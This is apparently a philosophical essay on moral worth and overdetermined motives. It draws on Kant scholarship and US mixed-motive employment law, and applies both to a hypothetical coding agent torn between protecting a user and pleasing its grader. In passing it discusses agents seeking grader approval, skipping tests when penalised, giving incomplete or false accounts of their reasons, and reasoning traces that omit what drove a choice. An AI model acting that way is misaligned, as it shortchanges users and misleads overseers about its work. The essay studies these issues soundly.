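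Henson thought the sorrowful helper fitted the battle citation, and he found the fitness report in Kant's later *Doctrine of Virtue*. This gave him a reply to Schiller, whose joke works only if Kant holds both that an inclination to help deprives the action of moral worth and that doing one's duty without moral worth is a moral failing. On Henson's reading, the *Groundwork* implies only the first claim. Someone who wins a hard fight against temptation deserves honour, but nobody has a duty to get into such fights. The *Doctrine of Virtue* implies only the second claim. Henson concluded that the two works were inconsistent and that Kant had paid too little attention to overdetermination.

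To apply these models to the coding agent, we have to replace duty with concern for the user. Many philosophers would allow this. According to Nomy Arpaly and Julia Markovits, people deserve praise when they act on the considerations that make an action right, even if they don't think the action is their duty. They often cite Huckleberry Finn, who helps Jim escape from slavery while believing that he is doing wrong.

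The agent can't earn a battle citation in any of the four cases, because expected approval always favours the full run. This would be far too strict a standard for explanations, since nobody with two motives could truthfully mention either. The fitness report is more promising because, like the sufficiency standard, it is favourable in Case 1 but not in Case 2. Markovits seems to have something similar in mind in a footnote quoted by Fearnley (2022) in *Moral worth, right reasons and counterfactual motives*. She suggests that some nonmoral motivation may be acceptable if the reasons that justify the action also "fully" motivate the person.

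### Herman's objection

The fitness report depends on what a person would have done without the other motive. Barbara Herman objected in *On the Value of Acting from the Motive of Duty* (1981) that this is not enough, because motives that favour the same act today may conflict when circumstances change, and the same person, with the same motives, might then do wrong. In Simmons's version of the shopkeeper example, the shopkeeper's moral motive would keep her honest if profit were not at stake, but her principle is, in effect, to be honest except when cheating is profitable. Whether she acts rightly therefore depends partly on her luck in being in a competitive market.

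The agent in Case 1 has the same weakness. Without the approval, it would still run the full suite. But suppose that the grader penalises slow runs, and that the agent cares as much about the penalty as it did about the approval. The full run now has 11 in its favour and 12 against it. The total is −1, below the threshold of 10, so the agent runs only the short tests, even though the user is in as much danger as before.

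Even a much smaller penalty would have this effect. If the penalty has a weight of *x*, the agent runs the full suite only if

11 − *x* ≥ 10,

so any penalty above 1 is enough to stop it. To withstand a penalty of 12, the user's benefit would need a weight of at least 22. A motive can therefore be sufficient alone and still have only half the strength it needs to overcome the other motive when the two conflict.

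Henson could respond by requiring that extra strength, but Herman rejects this reply, as Banham explains in *Barbara Herman and Kant on Moral Worth* (2011). If duty has to be strong enough to defeat every competing inclination, the fitness-report model becomes another battle-citation model. The worth of one action then depends on the person's general strength of character, which is virtue rather than moral worth. Herman holds that duty must be the primary motive, the one on which the person acts.

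Others dispute the test itself. Benjamin Ferguson, who describes Henson's interpretation as sufficiency-based in *Kant on duty in the groundwork* (2012), points out that one could look at what happens when the other motive is absent rather than opposed. Fearnley replies that the person treats the other motive as a reason for acting, so it is fair to ask what they would do if it became a reason against. This is a good reply if we want to know how far to admire someone, but it changes the meaning of "enough alone", because a motive that has to overcome a penalty isn't acting alone, just as one helped by approval isn't.

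Another difficulty is that someone who acts from duty may also need luck to do the right thing. Herman imagines someone with a strong desire to help who sees a person struggling with a heavy load at a museum. The desire would lead them to help even if the person was stealing art. But someone who acts from duty might also help a thief, if they wrongly believe that duty requires it. Thomas Hurka makes this point, as Isserow (2019) reports in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*. *Non-accidental rightness and the guise of the objectively good* makes the related criticism that if acting from duty guarantees right action, as Herman holds, then the motive of duty must be infallible.

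Simmons's deeper objection, which also applies to the numbers used here, is that Henson and Herman are both wrong to treat motives as pulls of different strengths. For Kant, a person either adopts a principle such as "I shall always be honest" or doesn't, and someone who has adopted it doesn't weigh honesty against profit. The good person and the bad person may feel the same two incentives, but the good person makes self-interest conditional on morality and the bad person does the reverse. On this reading, when an overdetermined action has moral worth, duty alone brings it about, though the profit motive would have been enough. The action is therefore a case of pre-emption and never has the structure of Case 1.

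This removes the luck, but only because Simmons makes the answer to Herman part of what it is to have the principle. He says the shopkeeper has really adopted the principle only if she would have been honest whatever the external circumstances. We would still have to know what she would do with a monopoly before crediting her with it.

### How robust a motive must be

If moral worth doesn't require complete independence from circumstances, it may still require some. Philosophers call a motive robust to the extent that it would have produced the right action in other situations. Sorensen (2014), in *Counterfactual Situations and Moral Worth*, discusses Oskar Schindler, the businessman who saved hundreds of Jewish workers from the Nazis. It seems to matter whether Schindler would have rescued people in most of the situations he might have faced or only in the one he did face. Sorensen thinks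 that these other situations count, but that what a person actually does counts for more than what they would have done in any one of them. He compares the view that only other situations count to judging drivers entirely by a standard test. Standard tests make some sense, but it would be strange to ignore the accidents a driver actually caused.

A motive can be robust without being especially strong. In Fearnley's example, Kirke and Lola each give a £500 bonus to UNICEF. Kirke's desire to do good has a strength of 50, but he also has a desire of 49 to keep the money, and he paces for hours before giving it away. Lola's desire to do good is only 40, but nothing opposes it. Fearnley cares about how easily each of them might have failed to give, and she doesn't think Kirke's stronger desire makes him more praiseworthy.

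Fearnley uses the same idea for overdetermined actions. A politician volunteers at a food bank because it will help her career and because she wants to relieve suffering, and either motive alone would have been enough. Praising every action of this kind would mean praising some people who were merely lucky, but praising none would deny credit to someone who helps a friend move house both because they promised and because they enjoy helping. Fearnley therefore praises the politician only if she acts for the right reasons in the actual situation and is also disposed to do so in a range of relevantly similar ones. Once she meets that threshold, she deserves more praise the wider the range.

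It is hard to say which situations belong in the range. Choosing those that differ least from what actually happened may not work, because a small difference can make an action much harder. Fearnley imagines Aisha, who runs a marathon for charity but would not have run it if she had tripped on a badly placed shoelace at the start and broken her ankle. That situation is very close to the actual one, but nobody thinks less of Aisha's run because of it.

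Fearnley's solution is to count normal situations instead of nearby ones. A situation can be normal because it is common or because it is how things are supposed to be. Broken ankles at the start of a marathon are uncommon, so Aisha keeps her credit. So does the dog-lover in Markovits's example, who risks his life to save strangers but would have abandoned them if his dog had been in danger at the same time. But bad publicity is normal for politicians, and the press is supposed to scrutinise them. If the politician would stay away from the food bank whenever visiting might embarrass her, and in many other normal situations where visiting didn't serve her interests, she deserves no praise. Fearnley doesn't say exactly how many normal situations a person would still have to act the same way in, and doubts that anyone could.

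In Case 1, the choice of range greatly changes how often the agent runs the full suite. Suppose the grader's influence could be anything from 12 in favour of the full run to 12 against it, with every value equally likely. The agent runs the full suite unless the influence against it exceeds 1, so it does so in 13 of the 24 units, just over half the range. If graders never penalise thoroughness in normal situations, the influence ranges only from 0 to 12 in favour, and the agent always runs the full suite. Its concern for the user is the same in both calculations. The two senses of "normal" could also conflict, since graders might be supposed to reward careful testing but often penalise it in practice.

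Whether the user's benefit would have been enough alone also depends on the other circumstances. If the full suite took longer and the threshold rose from 10 to 12, that benefit would no longer be enough, even with no grader against it. A defender of the sufficiency standard can avoid this by holding everything fixed except the other motive, as Verstein more or less does. Anyone who wants robustness has to let at least some of the other circumstances vary.

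### Isserow on accidents

Isserow thinks it is a mistake to look for robustness here at all. She begins with two plausible constraints on moral worth. The person must not have done the right thing by accident, and we should judge the action only by the motives that actually led to it. If the first constraint requires robustness, it conflicts with the second, because robustness depends on what the person would have done in other situations.

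To resolve the conflict, Isserow distinguishes what a counterfactual reveals from what makes an action praiseworthy. Suppose someone dives into dangerous rapids to save their poodle. The rescue is no less admirable if they would not have dived in for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane, but we do think less of it if they would not have dived in without an audience. According to Isserow, this is because needing an audience is evidence of the rescuer's actual motive. It suggests that they only wanted acclaim and didn't care about the dog's need.

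On her account, the person must care about the rightness of the action, or about what makes it right, for its own sake, and must bring it about competently, which requires justified beliefs. Cara wants to do her duty but doesn't know whether she should give to famine relief, so she flips a coin to decide. If she gives as a result, she does the right thing from a good motive, but only by accident. Devoted parents who make great sacrifices for their children can meet both requirements, even if the same devotion would make them treat other children unfairly in different circumstances. Fearnley thinks these parents can be praised on her own view too, because the only situations that matter on that view are those where the sacrifice would still be right.

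Isserow explicitly sets aside actions that have both a laudable motive and a less laudable one, so her account doesn't directly settle Case 1, but her distinction is useful there. That a penalty would stop the full run shows that the agent's concern for the user was not strong enough to overcome the penalty and the lost hour, not that the agent was indifferent to the user.

Her inference from the missing audience is less secure when there are two motives. Suppose the rescuer, like the agent in Case 2, is moved weakly by the dog's need and more strongly by the prospect of acclaim. The rescuer would have stayed on the bank without an audience, but the dog's need was still part of why they acted. The counterfactual shows only that the dog's need would not have been enough alone. It is some evidence that the rescuer didn't care about the dog, because someone who didn't care would have stayed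 on the bank, but someone who cared a little might have stayed too.

### Enough alone but idle

The sufficiency standard has the opposite problem in Case 4. The agent in Case 4 meets the standard as easily as the agent in Case 1, even though the Case 4 agent's concern for the user played no part in its decision.

Asking for more robustness doesn't help. Suppose the idle concern for the user could have supplied 22. It would have been enough even against a penalty of 12, since 22 − 12 still meets the threshold of 10. By this measure the concern is much more robust than in Case 1, but it still contributed nothing to this run.

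Simmons describes a very similar human case. A parent is committed to helping others on principle, but feeds their child out of love. The parent would do it on principle if love failed, but love actually brings about the action. Simmons separates the worth of a person from the worth of an action. The parent has moral worth because of their commitment, even though this act of feeding the child may have none. The same distinction is a natural way to understand Henson's fitness report, since it describes a soldier's condition rather than what the soldier did. Similarly, users may be able to rely on the agent in Case 4, but if it says that it ran the full suite for the user's sake, that is false.

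Fearnley's account gives the right answer about Case 4, because she requires the agent to act for the right reasons in the actual situation as well as in others. But we can't use her counterfactuals to determine whether the agent acted for the right reasons in the actual situation. They aren't even enough to determine whether the agent would do so in the other situations, because we would also have to know which reason the agent acted on in each of them.

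She also wonders whether the first requirement is necessary. In another version of her example, Lola is about to donate her bonus when the ceiling falls in and kills her. Lola would have given the money in every normal situation and in many abnormal ones, so it may seem harsh to deny her credit because of an accident. But without the requirement, the agent in Case 4 could be praised for its run because of a concern that had nothing to do with the run. One might accept that praise as a generous judgement of character, but such a concern cannot explain why the agent acted.

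### Credit and explanation

A true explanation can show that an action deserves no credit. In *Moral Worth* (2020), Isserow describes Arthur, who is about to feign illness to watch football instead of helping his friend Bert move house. Then he learns that Bert's new housemate is Betty, who is influential in Arthur's industry, and he promises to come at once. "I came to impress Betty" would be a true explanation, but it earns Arthur no praise. So an explanation isn't shown to be false just because the motive it names is too selfish or too weak to deserve credit.

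The sufficiency standard also has an odd result for explanations when neither motive is enough alone. Verstein's Felicia could overlook an employee's absences or his ethnicity, but not both. If an explanation may mention only reasons that would have been enough alone, she has no reason to give. The same would be true of a coding agent whose concern for the user and desire for approval each had a weight of 6. Together they reach 12, and the agent runs the full suite, but neither is enough by itself. Someone judging moral worth can withhold praise here, but someone explaining the run has to mention at least one of the two motives.

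Herman's stricter test leads to the same problem in Case 1. The user's benefit fails it because a penalty of 12 would stop the run, but approval fails too. Suppose the user urgently needed the program back. The hour-long run would then harm them, and concern for the user would count against it with a weight of 11. The net weight in favour would be only 12 − 11 = 1, so the agent would not run the full suite. If a motive must prevail in this kind of conflict to explain an action, the agent ran the suite for neither reason.

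Sufficiency matters more when an explanation is also a request for credit, as explanations of good deeds often are. The landlord who says he repaired the boiler because his tenants were cold probably hopes they will think well of him. They can fairly reply that he would have left them cold if there had been no fine. The user could give the agent in Case 2 the same reply if it expects thanks for running the full suite, even though concern for the user was part of why it did so. The agent in Case 1 has a better claim to thanks, because it would have spent the hour for the user's sake even if no grader had been watching.

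## Whether an agent can have two motives and act on only one

Case 4 shows that a motive can be strong enough to produce an action and still play no part in it. Perhaps we should ask which motive the agent acted on, not how strong each one was. Henson considered this idea when he imagined asking Kant why he lectured at Königsberg. Kant might have mentioned duty, enjoyment of lecturing, concern for his students and a wish not to seem irresponsible, and any of these might have been enough alone. As Jungmann de Castro (2005) reports in *Is Moral Worth Compatible with Cooperating Inclinations?*, Henson thought Kant could say that he lectured from duty, because duty would have been enough, or that he did not, because he had other motives too. Kant could also say that the strength of his motives doesn't settle which of them he acted on. Henson found this last answer implausible, but Herman, Christine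 Korsgaard and John Rawls generally favour it.

If they are right, the coding agent may have a complete defence. Suppose it knows that its grader would reward the full run, and wants the reward, but runs the suite only for the user's sake. This is Case 4 with the motives swapped. The user's benefit supplies 11, and expected approval could supply 12 but supplies nothing. When this agent says it ran the suite because a bug would harm the user, it tells the whole truth, because it acted on no other motive. But it is hard to explain how an agent can want something, see that an action will bring it about, and perform the action, yet not do so in order to get it.

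### Herman's primary motive

Herman's explanation relies on Kant's distinction between incentives and motives. An incentive is anything a person might count in favour of acting, such as profit, sympathy or respect for duty. It becomes a motive only when the person treats it as a reason and includes it in their maxim, the principle on which they act, as Nicol (2000) explains in *The Fate of Overdetermined Actions in Barbara Herman's Analysis*. Kant says in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (1793) that an incentive can determine someone's choice only if they have incorporated it into their maxim, a claim philosophers now call the incorporation thesis. Korsgaard concludes that incentives are considerations people take into account when deciding what to do, rather than direct causes of action.

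A shopkeeper may therefore know that honesty pays, and want the profit, but charge the fair price only because it is fair. Herman would say that this action is overdetermined with respect to incentives but not with respect to motives, and that duty is its primary motive. Isserow (2022), in *Doubts about Duty as a Secondary Motive*, lists three marks of a primary motive: the person would usually cite it to explain the action, it moves them to act, and it usually figures in their deliberation. In Case 4, the first two marks belong to different motives, because the agent cites the user's benefit but only approval moved it.

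In Herman's account, even when duty isn't the primary motive, it can also be a limiting condition, which rules out some actions without being the reason for the others. In Isserow's example, Beth wants to help her friend John move house. If a disaster relief effort needed her medical skills, her sense of duty would stop her. Otherwise she goes, out of friendship. Pomona College's lecture notes on Herman compare this limit to a desire for economy, which can rule out an expensive car but can't make anyone want a car. Duty is unusual among such limits because it can also move someone to act by itself.

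An explanation can therefore be complete without mentioning every condition on which the agent acted. Beth doesn't mislead John if she says she came because he is her friend. But some omissions are less innocent. The coding agent might run the suite purely for the user, but only on condition that its grader doesn't penalise long runs. That condition limits the agent's concern for the user without giving it a second motive for the run. "I did it for you" is true, but the user would probably want to know that a small penalty would have stopped the agent.

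Herman's account is less helpful when someone includes both incentives in their maxim. She says that an action has no moral worth if its maxim includes a nonmoral motive. Nicol objects that this leaves the original difficulty unsolved, because helping grudgingly from duty can still have moral worth, while helping from both duty and sympathy cannot. Even if Herman is right about moral worth, when an agent acted for both reasons, the presence of one doesn't disqualify the other as an explanation of the action.

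### The case against motives as forces

Vogelmann argues in *Willing and Wanting* (2021) that cases with several incentives refute a common picture of motivation. In this picture, desires are forces that, together with beliefs about how to satisfy them, push people towards actions. Desires that favour the same action combine into a stronger push, and people do whatever they are pushed towards most strongly. The numerical model of the coding agent is one such picture.

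Suppose Mary volunteers at a soup kitchen to relieve suffering. She also wants a university place and knows that volunteering will improve her chances, but that isn't why she does it. If desires always combined, her desire for a place would help move her to volunteer. Since an action aims at the objects of the desires that move the agent, she would be volunteering partly to get a place. She could then volunteer solely to relieve suffering only if she stopped wanting the place or forgot that volunteering would help her get it.

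People often say "I didn't do it for the money", and although this is often false, we don't treat it as impossible. Similarly, a rich person may want their partner to stay for love and not even partly for money, without wanting the partner to forget the money or stop caring about financial security. These examples don't prove that anyone ever acts on just one of two recognised incentives, so one could still reply that nobody is like Mary and that everyone in her position acts for both reasons. But anyone who says this must accept that the rich person is hoping for something impossible.

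Someone who thinks desires act like forces could instead say that desires sometimes fail to combine, and that Mary's desire for a place did not move her. Vogelmann thinks this makes her look irrational. Suppose volleyball practice moves to the same afternoon, and Mary's desire to play is slightly stronger than her concern for the hungry. If her desire for a place still does not move her, she goes to practice, even though she would judge volunteering better if she considered everything in its favour. If that desire begins to move her when she reflects, she becomes more motivated to volunteer merely because she would now have to miss practice to do it.

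Someone who buys a coat because it is warm may give no weight to how good it looks until they see that it is expensive, because until then its warmth is reason enough to buy it. Mary's desire for a place could stay idle in the same way while compassion is enough. So the example is a good objection to the claim that every recognised desire always influences what the agent does, but desires could still be causes.

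Another way to defend the view is to say that an action aims only at the goals whose motives would have been enough alone. In Case 1, the agent would then be acting for both reasons. But if losing the hour mattered slightly more, so that the threshold rose from 10 to 11.5, only approval, at 12, would be enough alone, and the agent would be running the suite only for approval. It is hard to see why a change in how much the hour matters should have this effect when neither motive has changed.

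Vogelmann thinks that we have a will, a capacity to decide which goal an action has. On this view, Mary settles on a plan to volunteer in order to relieve suffering, and her university place is not part of the plan. But explaining why she adopted only one goal is as hard as explaining why only one of her desires caused the action. It explains very little to say that she simply decided to. Rüdiger Bittner made a related objection to the incorporation thesis, arguing that if an incentive can't determine the will until the person incorporates it, it can't determine the will at all.

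### Motives that do not motivate

Noa Latham rejects Herman's account because he thinks we cannot make sense of someone who has several motives for an action but is moved by only one. Beck, whom Isserow quotes, likewise saw "an open contradiction" in saying that two motives would each lead to an action but only one was effective. Benjamin Ferguson reports in *Kant on duty in the groundwork* that Latham concludes we must take Kant at his word that an action has moral worth only if duty is the person's sole motive. If Latham is right about motives, the swapped version of Case 4 is impossible. A coding agent with approval as a motive would always act partly for approval, and could never truthfully say that it acted only for the user.

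The objection is partly about words, since the apparent contradiction in "a motive that doesn't motivate" disappears if we replace "motive" with "incentive". That leaves open whether someone can recognise an incentive, and care about it, without it affecting what they do. They can't if desires are like weights on a scale, which press down whenever they are present. But some potential causes have no effect, like the rock that the second vandal could have broken the window with but never threw. To rule out idle motives, one has to show that desires always exert some influence, as weights do.

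Ferguson thinks the dispute depends on whether Kant's theory of freedom is consistent with an "always causal" framework for motivation. He argues that if we adopt this framework, Herman's position fails, and so does her criticism of Henson. But he also rejects Latham's conclusion, and proposes a criterion for when duty determines an action even though the person has other motives. The coding agent could use a similar criterion to claim that the user's benefit determined the run. It could not claim that nothing else moved it, so its explanation would be true but incomplete.

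Ferguson also says, in a phrase that Isserow borrows, that Herman's account leaves motives such as sympathy "screened off" from a person's choice. This is a fair criticism if we hoped that people could act out of sympathy and still deserve full moral credit. The coding agent's defence, however, requires the prospect of approval to be screened off, because the agent's explanation is the whole truth only if that prospect had no influence on its choice.

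### "Because of this, not because of that"

Philosophers of action have had a similar dispute about Davidson's argument that reasons are causes. Dickenson (2007), in *Reasons, Causes, and Contrasts*, treats it as an argument to the best contrastive explanation (an explanation of why one thing happened and not another). He thinks the best explanation would also mention the strength of the agent's reasons. But people who deny that reasons are causes can appeal to strength too, so the argument no longer favours the causal view.

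George Botterill agrees that Davidson was inferring the best explanation, but doubts that there was anything to explain. In everyday psychology, it seems that someone can have two reasons for an action and act on only one. Botterill argues that this becomes doubtful once we see that reason explanations are contrastive.

*Explanation's Many Contrasts* illustrates contrastive explanation with the question of why Adam ate the apple. Someone who asks this might want to know why Adam ate it and Satan didn't, or why Adam ate it instead of leaving it on the tree. "Because he was hungry" can be a good answer to one question and a bad one to another. Philosophers call the alternatives that didn't happen foils.

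Suppose the coding agent in Case 1 had other ways to spend the hour. It could have read the code line by line, which would have protected the user just as well, but the grader would never have seen it. Or it could have run the full suite on an old copy of the program, which would have earned the same approval without protecting the user. The table shows how the explanation changes with the foil.

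| Why the full suite and not ... | Does the user's benefit favour the full suite? | Does approval favour it? | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| the short tests? | Yes | Yes | Both |
| reading through the code? | No | Yes | Approval, not the user's benefit |
| testing the old copy? | Yes | No | The user's benefit, not approval |

The agent has the same two motives in every row, and both influence what it does. If someone wonders why it didn't test the old copy, "for your sake, not for approval" is a true answer, and it doesn't imply that the desire for approval had no effect. But the user wants to know why the agent spent an hour on tests when it could have spent a minute. Both motives favour the full suite over the short tests, so the same answer to this question would be false.

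The strength of a reason can explain why someone chose one action over another that their weaker reasons favoured. But in Case 1 both reasons, with weights of 11 and 12, favour the same action, so the agent can't use the one extra unit of weight to show that approval was their only reason.

Still, even with contrasts, we have to ask which motive operated. Snedegar, in *Reason Claims and Contrastivism about Reasons*, argues that a consideration can be a reason for an action relative to some alternatives but not others. The two middle columns record only what the considerations favour in this sense, and they would be the same in Case 4. But there the user's benefit wouldn't explain why the agent didn't test the old copy, because the agent wasn't acting on that benefit. To fill in the last column, we had to know already that both motives operated. Botterill may be right that reason explanations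 answer contrastive questions, but this doesn't show that agents never act on just one of two reasons.

### What this view implies for the four cases

If what matters is which considerations the agent acted on, the agents in Case 1 and Case 2 each give a true explanation that leaves out one of their reasons. A consideration with a weight of 4 is as much a reason as one with a weight of 11, provided the agent acted on it.

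On this view, the landlord can feel faint pity for his tenants without making their comfort one of his reasons for repairing the boiler. If so, their being cold wasn't why he repaired it, and we don't need to decide how much pity would have been enough. The danger, as with Ginet's account, is that a landlord who is going to pay for the repair anyway can adopt his tenants' comfort as a reason without giving anything up.

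Case 3 gets the same verdict as Case 1 because the agent acted on both considerations. The verdict doesn't reflect the bias, because the view covers only what the agent took as its reasons, not why the danger to the user seemed so great.

In Case 4 the agent's explanation is still a rationalisation, but the case is poor evidence for Herman's side because the agent thought of the user only afterwards. Even someone who thinks desires are forces can accept that a consideration has no force until the agent thinks of it. The swapped version is a better test because the agent has both considerations in mind and acts on only one.

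### Evidence that a motive stayed idle

An agent who has two motives and acts on only one is much easier to describe than to recognise. Hutto (1999), in *A cause for concern*, objects that calling reasons causes doesn't explain how we determine which reasons we act on. The incorporation thesis doesn't explain this either. Davidson accepted that people can be wrong about their own motives. In his example, you want to save Charles pain and also want him out of the way, and you may be mistaken about which motive made you act.

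When an agent's deliberation is hidden, raising the threshold for acting is more informative than removing one motive, which doesn't distinguish Case 1 from Case 4. Suppose the full suite takes longer, so the threshold rises from 10 to 15. If both motives operate and their weights add, the agent still runs the suite in Case 1, with support of 23, and in Case 2, with 16. An agent moved only by approval has support of 12, and one moved only by the user's benefit has at most 11, so either would settle for the short tests. Nobody knows the weights in advance, but an observer could find the longest running time the agent accepts for each motive alone and check whether it accepts a longer one when both are present.

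One way to test whether an agent is acting on two motives together is to see whether she still acts when doing so requires a sacrifice she would make for both motives combined but not for either alone. If she doesn't, that is fairly good evidence that she is not acting on both together. If she does, the result is harder to interpret. Both motives may have operated from the start, or the greater sacrifice may have led her to draw on one she had not been acting on before. For example, Mary might draw on a second motive for going to the soup kitchen only when it clashes with volleyball.

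An observer can also watch what the agent checks. Vogelmann thinks of intentions as plans, and people who follow a plan check whether it is achieving its goal. Suppose the payment tests crash halfway through, but the log still records a complete run. An agent that wants to protect the user has a reason to run them again, while an agent that wants only approval already has what it wanted. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because the agent might think of the user only because of the crash. An agent that never looks at the log may also be taking approval for granted, just as most employees don't keep checking that they will be paid.

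The agent's written reasoning may never mention approval, or it may show the agent considering approval and setting it aside. Neither proves that approval had no effect on the choice. In the hint tests, models changed their answers because of hints that their reasoning didn't mention. An agent might also write that the grader would like the full run but that it is doing the run for the user. Botterill warns that such a statement, even if sincere, reports conscious reasoning and is not authoritative about the mechanism that produced the choice.

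Written reasoning allows an experiment that nobody can perform on a person. An experimenter could remove the prospect of approval from both the task and the reasoning, keep the rest of the reasoning fixed, and see whether the agent still runs the full suite. In Case 1 the remaining text would include the harm to the user, so the agent should still run it. In Case 4 the reasoning before the run wouldn't mention the user, so the agent should run only the short tests. But this works only if the text contains the deliberation that affects the decision. If the agent can also weigh considerations without writing them down, the harm to the user could replace approval as its reason for running the full suite in Case 4.

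## How courts judge a true reason mixed with a forbidden one

Courts in the United States often have to decide whether an employer would have made the same decision without a forbidden motive, though nobody can rerun the decision to check. Employers there may generally dismiss people for rudeness, poor work or almost any other complaint, but not because of their race or sex, and public employers may not punish protected speech. An employer accused of acting from a forbidden motive often cites a true complaint, which is then the stated reason, while the forbidden motive is the omitted one.

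### A teacher and an accountant

In *Mt. Healthy City School District v. Doyle* (1977), a school board had declined to renew the contract of a teacher, Fred Doyle. The board's stated reasons were that he had told a local radio station about a memo on teachers' dress and that he had made obscene gestures at students. The First Amendment protected the call to the radio station but not the gestures.

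The lower courts ruled for Doyle because the call had played a substantial part in the decision. The Supreme Court rejected that test because it would let a teacher who was about to lose his job anyway save it by saying something controversial. It held that Doyle had to show his speech was a motivating factor, but the board would still win if it proved it would have made the same decision without the speech. It sent the case back for the lower courts to settle that question.

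The accounting firm Price Waterhouse put Ann Hopkins's candidacy for partnership on hold. People at the firm found her harsh, difficult to work with and impatient with staff. But the head of her department advised her to walk, talk and dress more femininely and to wear make-up and jewellery, and another adviser suggested charm school. The complaints about her manner could have been accurate and sincere without being the firm's only reason.

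*Price Waterhouse v. Hopkins* (1989) produced no majority opinion. Sullivan explains in *Making Too Much of Too Little* that six justices agreed that once Hopkins had shown that her sex played a part, the firm had to prove it would have made the same decision anyway. All six would have cleared the firm if it proved this. Four of them, led by Justice Brennan, required Hopkins to show that sex was a "motivating" factor. Justices White and O'Connor each wrote of a "substantial" factor, and O'Connor also wanted direct evidence.

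Brennan's group also explained what it meant by a motivating part. Sex played a motivating part if a truthful employer, asked for its reasons at the moment of decision, would have included the fact that the candidate was a woman.

### The same-decision defence

Lawyers call what the firm had to prove the same-decision defence. Suppose the complaints about Hopkins's manner had a weight of *r*, her sex counted against her with a weight of 12, and the firm rejected candidates when the total reached 10. The argument then runs as follows:

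1. Hopkins shows that her sex was one of the firm's motives.
2. The court imagines the same decision without that motive, which removes the 12.
3. Everything else stays as it was at the time, including the firm's standards and what it knew about her.
4. Only *r* is left, so the firm would have rejected her anyway if *r* is at least 10.

The firm therefore has to prove that its stated reason was sufficient on its own. When there are only two motives, this is equivalent to proving that the forbidden one was not a but-for cause.

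Brennan's group added that a good reason would not help the firm unless it had actually motivated the decision at the time. The firm also had to show that it would have made the same decision, not just that the decision would have been justified. Without these requirements, the four steps would excuse an employer who, like the agent in Case 4, thought of a good enough reason only afterwards.

Verstein points out that a court using this test can often ignore how strong the forbidden motive was. If the lawful complaint would have been enough on its own for the employer to act, even overwhelming prejudice was not a but-for cause. Otherwise, the prejudice must have been one, because the employer did act.

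The Supreme Court seems to have overlooked this in *Hunter v. Underwood* (1985). Alabama's constitution disenfranchised people convicted of crimes of "moral turpitude". The state's lawyers argued that the provision was also aimed at poor white people, which was distasteful but lawful. The Court replied that this purpose did not cancel the racist one, which it was sure had been a but-for motivation. Verstein objects that the trial court had never fully examined how strong the purpose against poor whites was, and without knowing that, nobody could say whether the racist purpose had been necessary.

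### Which test governs which claim

A House committee complained that, under *Price Waterhouse*, an employer could be shown to have discriminated and still face no sanction. Congress responded with the Civil Rights Act of 1991, which changed Title VII, the part of the 1964 Civil Rights Act that bars job discrimination. An employer now breaks the law if race, colour, religion, sex or national origin was "a motivating factor" in a decision, even if there were other factors. The same-decision defence only limits what the employee can recover. A court may still declare that the employer broke the law, forbid it to do so again and award legal fees, but it may not award damages or order the employer to hire, reinstate or promote anyone.

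The Supreme Court did not extend this rule to other claims. The majority read "because" in the statute as requiring a but-for cause in both *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), on age discrimination, and *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013), on retaliation against employees who complain of discrimination. *Comcast v. National Association of African American-Owned Media* (2020) applied the same test to section 1981, an older law against racial discrimination in contracts. Sullivan adds *Babb v. Wilkie* (2020), where the Court held that age must play no part in personnel decisions about federal employees, but that employees must show age was a but-for cause to get compensation.

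| Claim | What the employee must prove | Result if the lawful reason was enough alone |
|---|---|---|
| Protected speech, public employer | Speech was a motivating factor | Employer wins if it proves this |
| Race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, Title VII | The trait was a motivating factor | Employer is liable, but owes no damages if it proves this |
| Retaliation, Title VII | But-for cause | Employer wins |
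| Age, private employer | But-for cause | Employer wins |
| Race in contracts, section 1981 | But-for cause | Employer wins |
| Age, federal employer | Age played any part | Employer is liable, but owes no compensation |

*Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), which held that Title VII protects gay and transgender employees, also explained the but-for test. Justice Gorsuch wrote that the test is to change one thing at a time and see whether the outcome changes, and that an event often has several but-for causes. If a car crash happens after one driver runs a red light and the other fails to signal, both failures may be but-for causes. So an employer cannot escape liability just by citing another factor that contributed to its decision.

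This helps employees whose employer needed both motives. Gorsuch imagined an employer who dismisses a woman for supporting the Yankees but would have tolerated the same allegiance in a man. Her sex and her support for the team are both but-for causes, like Felicia's two motives in Verstein's example. There is no such help in Case 1, where removing either motive alone would not change the decision. If the lawful complaint had a weight of 11 and age prejudice a weight of 12, an employee suing under *Gross* would lose, even though the prejudice was stronger and was enough on its own for the dismissal.

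### Four standards and two cases

Courts also deal with mixed motives outside employment law. Verstein compared many areas of law and found four standards in wide use. To apply them to the coding agent, suppose the law forbids it to run tests for its grader's approval but lets it run them for the user's benefit. The lawful motive then has a weight of 11 in Case 1 and 4 in Case 2, and the forbidden motive has a weight of 12 in both.

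| Standard | The agent is liable if ... | Case 1 | Case 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sole motive | it had no lawful motive | Not liable | Not liable |
| But-for motive | the lawful motive was not enough alone | Not liable | Liable |
| Primary motive | the forbidden motive was stronger | Liable | Liable |
| Any motive | the forbidden motive was present | Liable | Liable |

The sole-motive standard applies when Congress ends the social security benefits of convicts. Congress may not do this purely to punish them retroactively, but the law is valid if Congress also wanted, even slightly, to save money. At the other extreme, a company that houses recovering addicts may pay an agent to find tenants. But if it also provides drug treatment funded by Medicare, the public health insurance programme, and the payment is even partly for finding patients, the whole payment is illegal.

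Courts apply the primary-motive standard to electoral districts. A legislature may draw them to protect its members' seats but not mainly to isolate racial minorities. "Primary" here just means stronger, which is not how Herman used the word. In Case 1, the result under this standard depends on a single unit of weight. If approval contributed 10.5 instead of 12, the user's benefit would be the primary motive and the agent would not be liable, although each motive would still be enough on its own.

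Two of these standards correspond to views about explanation that philosophers have defended. Verstein shows that the sole-motive standard is equivalent to excusing a defendant who had any lawful motive. This resembles the view that an explanation is true if it names a real cause, however small. The but-for standard is equivalent to excusing a defendant whose lawful motive would have been enough on its own, which is the condition in Henson's fitness report. Of the four standards, only the but-for standard gives different results in Cases 1 and 2.

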